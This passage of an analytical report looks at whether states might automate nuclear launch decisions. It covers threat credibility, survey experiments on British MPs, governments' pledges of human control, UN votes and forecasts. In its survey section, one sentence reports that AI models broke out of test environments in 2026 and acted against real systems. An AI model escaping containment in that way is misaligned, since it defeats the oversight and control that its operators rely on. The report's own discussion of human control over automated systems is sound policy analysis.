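| A machine that often misfires | 8% | 4% | 4 points | Defy |

An automated launch system would therefore be most useful for making threats if the target believed that defying the threat was certain to trigger a launch and that complying was certain to prevent one. The problems with warning systems and AI judgement described earlier make it hard to believe that complying would be certain to prevent a launch.

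The 5 percent threshold comes entirely from the assumed ratio of 20 to 1. If the target thought that backing down would invite further demands, it would have more to lose by backing down, and the ratio would be lower. At 5 to 1, it should hold out until backing down would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points.

### The experiment on British MPs and citizens

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. Their preprint, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), describes two surveys of the British public, with 800 people in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024, and a survey of 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. A peer-reviewed version, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), followed in January 2026.

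In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but had not mentioned nuclear weapons. They then read that he had promised to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. Some read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. The MPs read both of these last two versions, in random order.

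Members of the public found the automated threat more believable, by over 13 percentage points according to Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article. The preprint gives 12.3 points for the first survey, so the larger figure may come from the second. The first survey told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second used milder wording that left this out, because a real system might include an override.

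In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying Russia when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was ordinary. In the second survey, automation made no statistically significant difference to people's willingness to defy Russia.

Among the MPs, by contrast, support for defying Russia was nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, equivalent to about ten or eleven of the 117. But they did not find the automated threat more believable. On average they put the probability of a Russian strike at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

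This is a problem for the commitment argument, which holds that automation works by making the target think a strike is more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and backed down to be safe. Or they may have felt that a machine gave them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The survey did not test either explanation.

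The answers about accidents make the result even odder. On average, MPs put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO complied, at 28.2 percent with automation and 26.3 percent without. Backing down would therefore have removed about 11 percentage points of risk with automation and 12 without. In the first public survey, automation raised the expected chance of an accident by over 13 points, slightly more than it raised the expected chance of a deliberate strike. By the logic of the example, automation should not have made either group more willing to back down.

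Most MPs also seem to have cared a great deal about Estonia or the alliance. Their opposition to defying Russia averaged only 3.0 on a seven-point scale, even when the threat was automated. If backing down lowers the risk of a strike by 11 percentage points, defiance makes sense only for someone who thinks a strike would be less than about nine times as bad as losing what is at stake.

The effect on MPs is also statistically fragile. It was 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04. The preprint appears to use a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The nine-percentage-point figure comes from reducing the scale to support or no support, and has a p-value of about 0.01.

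Making the threat explicit mattered more consistently than automating it. Compared with Putin's vague warning, both explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the MPs think a strike was more likely and made them less willing to defy him. A leader who wants to sound more convincing can therefore get much of the benefit from an explicit threat without automating the launch.

### Bluffing and verification

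The participants knew from the scenario that the automatic system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy that it had such a system, which Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge would be hard. No state would hand over the source code, because it might reveal a weakness. A test launch would prove little about whether a person or a machine gave the order, as was true of the Soviet rehearsal in 1984.

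A leader would also have a strong incentive to lie about having automated a launch. Suppose, again for illustration, that getting his way is worth 1 to him, that nuclear war would set him back 20, and that his target backs down 40 percent of the time. If he keeps the decision himself and would launch 3 percent of the time when defied, his average gain is 0.40 and his average loss is 0.36. If he instead installs a machine that fires 90 percent of the time when the target defies it, and this raises the share of targets who back down to 49 percent, his average gain is 0.49 and his average loss is about 9.2. The machine would have to make the target back down about 95 percent of the time to be as good for him as the ordinary threat.

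He would do much better to announce the machine without building it. An enemy can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt any such announcement. But even a small chance that the claim is true may be enough to make the enemy back down. In the earlier example, ignoring accidents, the enemy should back down if it thinks that chance is just over 2 percent. If the ratio were 5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the chance would need to be about 20 percent.

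For a leader who expects defeat to end his regime, getting his way might be worth 15 instead of 1. The machine would then need to succeed about 72 percent of the time. That is still a terrible gamble, but a desperate leader might take it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that claims of automation would be most believable from such leaders and from autocrats known to distrust their armies. Spies or intercepted messages might also help confirm a claim.

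If the leader can turn the machine off, the enemy may expect him to do so at the last moment, and the threat is then little more credible than an ordinary one. Without an off switch, though, nobody can stop the machine after a false alarm, which is what worried the Soviet planners who rejected command rockets that would launch unless someone stopped them.

Soviet history gives little support to the idea that states want these systems for making threats. Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, and it never adopted the 1980s proposal, much like Lowther and McGiffin's, to announce an automatic mode in a crisis.

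Secrecy also makes it hard to prove that a system doesn't exist. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding international ban on automated launches, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. They think a public commitment would still give states more to lose by cheating, and that helping nuclear powers feel sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack would weaken the defensive motive for automating.

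### Would leaders give the decision away?

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, thinks the fear of an automated launch is misplaced. In AI Frontiers in June 2026, he argued that politicians trust their own judgement too much to let a machine choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone start a nuclear war. He added that an elected leader who proposed automating a launch would face public outrage, noting that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time.

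Singer says autocrats are even less likely to share the power to launch nuclear weapons. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and the Chinese military wants AI that helps Beijing control its forces more closely. Singer cites a study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related work, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because a government is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear project in a published tender.

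He adds that AI's speed is of little use in nuclear war. In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, many of them moving, and AI helped them keep up. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly choose large, fixed targets years in advance.

That is right for cities and missile silos, but less true of mobile missiles, which American strategy also aims to destroy. Vaddi points out that a missile launcher hidden in a forest may have moved since the last satellite picture, so the United States might use two or three nuclear weapons on it to be sure. AI could help find the launcher, but that is decision support. Speed also matters more for launching on warning than for choosing targets, and Singer himself worries that new weapons will leave leaders with too little time.

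Singer's political argument is very strong against an autonomous launch decision. A leader who let a machine judge whether to start a nuclear war would give up power while alive and able to use it, for no clear gain. McGuire's experience in government supports this argument. In 2021, McGuire suggested that the United States should promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would want to let AI make them.

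The argument is weaker against conditional automatic retaliation. Soviet leaders were autocrats who guarded their authority closely, but they still approved Perimeter, a system that could launch without them, because they had to switch it on and it would act only if they were dead or out of reach. A leader gives up little by deciding what should happen after his death. He may even feel safer, since an enemy has less to gain by killing him. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would keep similar control by choosing the responses and the mode, though automatic mode could also act while the president was alive.

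Public outrage might not prevent such a system either. Soviet citizens had no say over Perimeter, and American presidents kept their pre-delegation orders secret for decades. In a democracy, news of an automated system would probably leak eventually, but the system could be in service for years first.

More of these motives apply to North Korea than to any other nuclear state. It has a small arsenal, much stronger conventional opponents, and a neighbour that has openly planned to strike its leadership in a war. Under a law it passed in September 2022, its forces will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan drawn up in advance, if an attack endangers their command system. This may mean pre-delegation, with officers acting on standing orders, and there is no public evidence of a machine that would launch the strike. Kim Jong Un has executed several generals,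 and pre-delegation would require him to rely on his military commanders to carry out the order after his death.

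## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will, or should, control the use of nuclear weapons. These promises aren't treaties, they don't define "human control", and outsiders can't check whether governments keep them. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the work that informs the decision and carries it out.

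North Korea and Israel have made no such promise. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from either in October 2025, and neither appears in the Arms Control Association's July 2026 list of pledges. Israel does not admit that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep people in control of them.

### The wording of the seven pledges

The broadest wording comes from a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in August 2022 to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

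Two months later, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, in its report to the next NPT conference, but dropped the words "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read literally, the new wording might allow just one person somewhere in the process, whereas the old wording required a person in every critical action. This may only be tidier drafting, and there is no sign that officials intended to change the policy.

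Britain had already promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. France cited the joint paper again in its 2026 report.

Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial machine translation). This seems to cover everything nuclear, though a decisive role for humans could still leave a role for machines. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the military had not fully studied the technology. That objection could disappear as the technology improves.

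China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that people control all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". The last phrase does not cover a launch by a machine that China's leaders had deliberately switched on, because that launch would not be unauthorised.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

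Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges other nuclear states to endorse it. It also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the broad wording of the 2022 joint paper almost exactly.

| State | Main statements | The decision | Information and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 policy, reaffirmed in 2026 | Covered | Both covered |
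| Britain | 2022 AI strategy and joint paper | Covered | "Critical" actions covered |
| France | 2022 joint paper, cited again in 2026 | Covered | "Critical" actions covered |
| Russia | 2026 NPT report | People have a "decisive role" | Possibly covered, but the wording is vague |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States; 2025 white paper | Covered | Weapons covered, but not clearly information |
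| India | Two statements in 2026 | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan | Comment to the UN; 2024 Blueprint | Covered | Covered only by the Blueprint |
| Israel, North Korea | None | | |

### What the narrower pledges allow

Suppose a government lets software judge whether an attack is real and draft the possible responses. The president picks one, and a computer launches the missiles without any crew. This would fit India's wording, because a person made the decision, but it would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 joint paper, because nobody would have checked the warning or carried out the order.

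The scope of the broader wording depends on the word "critical", and Su and colleagues found that governments have not specified which actions count as critical. American software already filters data from warning satellites, a step that is clearly critical to informing a president. The United States evidently considers this acceptable, presumably because officers then assess the warning. The pledge can therefore mean only that people have some part in the important work, not that they do all of it.

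That still allows extensive use of AI. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The command has other duties besides nuclear weapons, so his statement doesn't prove that machine learning helps to assess missile attacks.

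All seven pledges conflict with an autonomous launch decision, though Russia's and China's leave some room for argument. None of them prohibits building a nuclear torpedo that steers itself after people have launched it. Conditional automatic retaliation is harder to classify. A leader who switched on such a system could claim to have made the decision in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin argue about their proposed American dead hand. The broader wording is harder to get around this way because it also requires human involvement in carrying out the order.

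### Section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement

The US Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Under it, the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. A system that launched missiles unless somebody stopped it would not meet this requirement, nor would one that could launch them without crews, as Perimeter's command rockets could.

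The principle covers only the execution of a decision, so AI could still advise the president on whether to launch. It is also a statement of policy that uses "should not" rather than the "shall not" of a firm prohibition. An administration that ignored it would probably have more to fear from Congress, which controls the budget, than from a court.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision and does not legally bind either country. Biden left office two months later. The Trump administration has since restated American policy in its own report, but this does not renew the understanding with China.

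Neither leader explained how he would put the principle into practice. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported no active discussions between the major nuclear states on how to apply or enforce it.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025), the record of the draft, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as sponsors. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems continue until countries eliminate all nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming such control.

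The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Several of these states had already promised something similar. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes their objections to the text. The United States, Britain and France objected that it left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it was too early for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems and to recognise that nuclear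 states run those systems differently and disclose different amounts about them.

These votes are weak evidence that the opponents want automated launches. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states were guarding against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. The resolution's demand also covers whole command systems, which include far more than the launch decision. Russia's objection is the least convincing, because it could postpone the subject indefinitely if the nuclear states never hold their own discussion.

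American policy towards UN work on military AI has hardened. The United States supported a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. US officials warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5. The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

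Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control for a different reason. In private meetings, their officials have worried that it might make a nuclear strike seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. In 2023 the United States sought support for a political declaration on military AI that originally included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that the sentence was removed after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it.

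Other meetings in 2026 produced no shared commitment from the nuclear states. The NPT conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the American, Russian and French statements there remain national ones. In December, a conference of the members of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted it, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

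### Two more years for conventional weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to conclude a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

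At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments gave a group of experts two years to draft an "instrument", a deliberately vague word for an agreement. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker, the Turkish news outlet Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not started negotiations on one.

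Most countries want to go further. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on these weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Shortly before the Geneva conference, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can block what the others support.

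The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, along with limits on the rest. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is right, the ban would cover the quadcopters used there, because they targeted soldiers. A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles could remain in service under restrictions.

The experts will also have to deal with an old argument over what people must control. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. Britain says the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and how it is used. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and talks instead about machines carrying out the intentions of commanders and operators. Pakistan's nuclear pledge includes the phrase Russia objects to, so even the seven states that have made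 pledges might struggle to agree on a joint text.

Whatever the experts draft won't settle the nuclear question, because the convention deals with conventional weapons. But it could include a definition of human control that nuclear negotiators could use.

### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can restrict military use in their terms of service, but they can also change those terms. Until January 2024 OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. It then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its products to develop or use weapons.

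Such terms bind customers, but a company can agree to different terms with a defence ministry. They don't apply to software the ministry writes itself. They would also do little to prevent automatic retaliation, which doesn't need modern AI.

### How a person can be in the loop without control

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time an officer could read a warning and press a button, but could hardly check it against other evidence or consult anyone. If software had labelled the missile nuclear, the officer's approval would have added very little human control.

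More time doesn't guarantee human control either if a machine chooses the options. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, warns in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by an algorithm. Suppose a program ranks 40 possible responses and shows a president the top three, all of them nuclear strikes. Calling the enemy's leader ranked 11th. The president chooses freely among the three, so the government has kept a promise that a human will decide. It could also claim to have kept the broader American promise if an officer had approved the menu.

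A 2024 UN report on conventional autonomous weapons gives a better idea of what effective control would require. Governments told the UN that operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation to follow the law, and that they must be able to use their own judgement, limit the targets and the area, change the mission, and stop the weapon. By the same standard, an officer assessing a nuclear warning would need the original sensor data, enough time to study it, and freedom to reject the software's conclusion without being punished.

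A government could partly measure this with drills. If officers rejected all of 60 planted false warnings, it could be about 95 percent confident that they would accept fewer than one in 20 such warnings under the same conditions. But officers who know it's a drill may be more sceptical than usual, and hiding the drill from people who handle nuclear warnings would be dangerous.

Some experts whom Su and colleagues cite say that pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to back them up. That is a little too harsh, because a public pledge gives officials and legislators grounds to object when somebody proposes removing a human from the process, even if it doesn't specify how much that human should be able to do.

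### Can anyone verify these promises?

Inspectors who count missile silos can't tell from them whether a person or a program would give the launch order. A government could show visitors a control room with two officers and two keys, then install software elsewhere that bypasses the officers. If inspectors examined the software, their findings would hold only until the next update.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states start by agreeing on which features of AI they find destabilising, and set strict testing standards at home. Kimball wants the major nuclear states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control and to discuss technical "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These measures could reduce accidents even if other countries couldn't verify them, since each government has its own reasons to avoid a mistaken launch.

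Kimball also wants countries to stop relying on prompt nuclear retaliation, a change that would be easier to verify than software. A country that stores its warheads away from its missiles can't launch them within minutes, even if its computers detect an attack, and inspectors could check where the warheads are. China, which long stored most of its warheads that way, now appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

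## What the forecasts say and why they disagree

No well-known public forecast gives the chance that a state will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Forecasters have estimated the chances of related events, such as neural networks entering nuclear command systems, governments promising to keep people in control, and nuclear weapons killing millions. Their estimates range from 1 percent to 94 percent, so a figure quoted without its question can make an automated launch sound either impossible or likely.

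### Neural networks in nuclear command by 2028

The closest forecast is in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, produced it with Metaculus, a website where people predict events and build a track record. Metaculus supplied professional forecasters from the most accurate 2 percent of its users. The report came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, although its web address suggests 2024.

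The forecasters' median estimate was a 20 percent chance that the United States would integrate an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, into its NC3 by 1 January 2028, and a 15 percent chance that China would do the same. An integration would count only if credible public reports revealed it by 1 January 2038.

Many uses of a neural network would qualify, including planning a missile's path, ranking targets, removing noise from a signal and resisting jamming. The network has to be an essential component, but an older system may check its output. A filter that removes static from a radio link could therefore make the answer "yes" without changing the president's authority. A computer built from 1970s relays would not count even if it launched missiles by itself, because it would contain no neural network.

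The forecasters expected only limited uses, with noise removal and trajectory planning among the more likely ones. The deadline hasn't passed, but there are signs of adoption. In September 2026 Shanahan and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote that AI was entering the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command, while policy still kept it out of launch decisions. Their remark, in the foreword to a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), *AI and the Future of National Security*, goes further than Shanahan's statement a year earlier that no nuclear state was known to intend direct integration. They may have been counting older, rule-based programs as AI, so the remark doesn't settle the 2022 question.

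### How secrecy lowers a forecast

The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to integrate neural networks, because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems in the way. Yet their median for China was lower. One forecaster's figures show how both can be true:

P(integration and public report) = P(integration) × P(public report given integration)

- United States: 60% × 35% = 21%
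- China: 70% × 15% = 10.5%

This forecaster thought that Chinese integration would probably happen and that the public would probably not find out about it. Reading the 10.5 percent as the chance of integration would understate the forecaster's estimate by a factor of almost seven.

On the same figures, a lack of reports would be only weak evidence against integration. If there were no report about the United States by 2038, the forecaster's belief in American integration should fall from 60 to 49 percent, because a hidden integration (60% × 65% = 39%) would be almost as likely as no integration (40%). For China, it should fall from 70 to about 66 percent.

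How likely a government is to disclose an automated launch system would depend on why it built one. A leader who wants to make a threat more believable, the motive Schwartz and Horowitz studied, has to announce the system, while one who only wants a backup can keep it secret, as Moscow did with Perimeter. Public reports are therefore likely to overstate the share of systems meant for threats, and some of those systems may be bluffs.

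### The forecasts of armed uncrewed vessels

Wehsener and colleagues also published forecasts of when each country would field an uncrewed naval vessel with offensive weapons outside tests and exercises. They thought fielding one might signal greater openness to military AI. The median date for the United States was September 2025, with a 25 percent chance by May 2024 and a 75 percent chance before November 2027. The median for China was May 2026, with a 29 percent chance of a date after January 2028.

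Both median dates have passed, but that doesn't show whether the forecasts were good. Scoring them would require a dated public account of an armed vessel on a real mission. Test firings, such as the US Navy's launch of an SM-6 missile from the uncrewed ship *Ranger* in 2021, don't count. Some forecasters suspected in 2022 that one of the countries had already fielded such a vessel without anyone reporting it. If neither country has fielded one yet, the American forecast is still not far off, since it gave a one in four chance of a date after November 2027.

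The forecasters had a good argument that technology would not be the main obstacle. Israel's Protector, an uncrewed boat that can carry a remote-controlled gun, had been in service since 2005. A month after the report, Ukraine strengthened their case by attacking the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with uncrewed boats full of explosives. But remote-controlled boats would also count, so even a clear "yes" would be weak evidence about autonomy and weaker still about nuclear launches.

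### Forecasts of promises

In November 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether governments would promise that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In response to *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions...* (2021), 41 forecasters put the chance of an American promise at 78 percent. The Biden administration made one in October 2022, and Metaculus resolved the question as "yes".

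The forecasters gave a 1 percent chance on each of three companion questions: *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm...*, the same question about China (2021) and another about any other nuclear-armed state (2021). Metaculus resolved all three as "no". The 1 percent figures seem to be the last ones before the questions closed at the end of 2023, when any announcement would have had to come within days, so they probably show little forecasting skill. China joined the United States in affirming human control less than a year later, so a slightly longer deadline might have changed the answer on China.

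The result for other nuclear states is odd because Britain and France had made their promise in the joint paper of August 2022, well before the deadline. Metaculus may have overlooked the paper, or it may have wanted a plainer statement that only humans may decide, though the American promise it accepted had much the same wording as the joint paper. The way a question is resolved can be a poor record of what governments did.

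Two open Metaculus questions are related to autonomous nuclear strike systems, but neither is directly about automating a launch. On *Will the US President continue to have unrestricted authority to use nuclear...*, 98 forecasters gave a 94 percent chance that the president will still have this authority by 2030. The president could lose it if Congress required a second official's consent. But a president could also keep the authority and use it to set up an automatic launch system, so even a 100 percent forecast would not rule out such a system in the US. The other question, by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024), is whether nuclear deterrence will still hold five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that it will not. AI could undermine deterrence without anyone automating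 a launch, for example by finding submarines.

### Surveys of nuclear catastrophe and loss of control

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 experts and 1 percent among 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words.

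A few of their answers bear on the motives for automation. The median participant's forecast did not change if missile submarines were assumed to be easier to detect, although McGuire treats easier detection as a serious danger. The median expert thought the risk would fall by 20 percent if every nuclear state reviewed its systems for ways that weapons might go off by accident or mistake, while superforecasters said 10 percent. Such a review might catch a badly designed automatic system, but these figures cover every kind of accident and mistake.

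IST's 2026 survey covers 111 American national-security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked in government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent did not want AI to control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) autonomously. These answers are preferences, and someone who holds them can still expect a rival government to do the opposite.

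The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Such a loss of control need not involve a nuclear weapon. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI models broke out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems, which some respondents might count as a small case of lost control.

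Only 42 people answered the survey's nuclear section, all of them based in the United States and recruited by IST through professional networks. Half found the integration of AI into NC3 concerning, and 21 percent viewed it positively. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could move the 50 percent figure by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

The survey also suggests that many specialists are unused to questions about probability. When IST asked for early, middle and late dates for the arrival of advanced AI, 19 of the 111 specialists gave dates in an impossible order, such as an "early" date later than their best guess. The researchers corrected two of these answers, which were exact reversals, and kept only the middle date from the other 17.

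### Why none of these figures measures launch automation

| Date | Forecasters | Event or statement | Result | Why it doesn't measure an autonomous launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Metaculus professionals, in Wehsener and colleagues | A neural network in NC3 by 2028, publicly known by 2038 | US 20%, China 15% | A noise filter counts; a launch computer without a neural network doesn't |
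| September 2022 | The same team | First armed uncrewed naval vessel in operational use | Median dates: US September 2025, China May 2026 | Remote-controlled boats with conventional weapons count |
| 2021–2022 | 41 Metaculus users | An American promise that humans will decide | 78%; resolved yes | A government can break a promise |
| 2021–2023 | 77 to 79 Metaculus users per question | The same promise by Russia, China or another nuclear state | 1% each; resolved no | A government can keep humans in control without promising to |
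| Open | 98 Metaculus users | The US president keeps unrestricted nuclear authority by 2030 | 94% | A president could use that authority to automate a launch |
| Open since July 2024 | Metaculus users | Nuclear deterrence no longer holds five years after AGI | 30% | Deterrence can fail in other ways |
| October 2024 | 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and a public sample, in Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons before 2045 | 5%, 1% and 10% | People can start such a war, and an automatic system might never fire |
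| April–July 2026 | 111 American practitioners, in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% | The AI need not control any weapon |
| April–July 2026 | The same practitioners | Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% agree | It is a preference |

Nobody can infer a forecast of automation from the catastrophe figures. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state will automate a launch by 2045, and a 5 percent chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. Another puts the chance of automation at 50 percent but trusts the engineers more, and puts the chance of the system causing a catastrophe at 1 percent. For both, automation adds half a percentage point to the total risk. They could give Williams and colleagues identical answers even though one thinks automation is five times as likely as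 the other does.

A better question would be whether any nuclear-armed state will, by 2036, have a system in service that can send valid launch orders without a person approving them at the time. Forecasters would need to answer separately for a system that retaliates automatically under fixed conditions and one that assesses the situation itself. They should also estimate the chance that the public would find out about such a system, so that readers could distinguish between a system that is unlikely to exist and one that is likely to stay secret.

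### Can anyone forecast nuclear events?

Even a well-worded question might not produce a reliable forecast. A weather forecaster can check hundreds of rain predictions against what happened. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) point out that nuclear forecasters have almost nothing to check their predictions against. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945, and even that case may not be relevant, because Japan did not know the weapons existed and so the threat of them could not have made it surrender. Since then, nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises.

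Skilled forecasters can disagree enormously in these conditions. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005 percent to 0.02 percent, a spread that a published median would have hidden. Kwong and colleagues describe the gap as seven orders of magnitude, though it is slightly less, a factor of four million.

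They then held three workshops in 2024 on possible American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries involved. The participants read about imaginary crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next. The thresholds included 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, an adversary's nuclear use in the region and American nuclear use.

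The estimates still varied very widely. Kwong and colleagues attribute this mostly to real disagreement about how wars escalate, and less to the method. They think the exercise helped show where people disagreed, such as whether a nuclear alert would come before or after the 100 additional deaths. Numerical estimates can therefore help identify the source of a disagreement even when nobody should rely on them as probabilities.

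The outcomes of earlier surveys don't help much either. Williams and colleagues list a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which 79 national-security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but there was a four-in-five chance of that even if the experts were right. Smaller risks take far longer to test. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent every 20 years, it would take about 59 such periods without one, or nearly 1,200 years, to reject that figure with 95 percent confidence.

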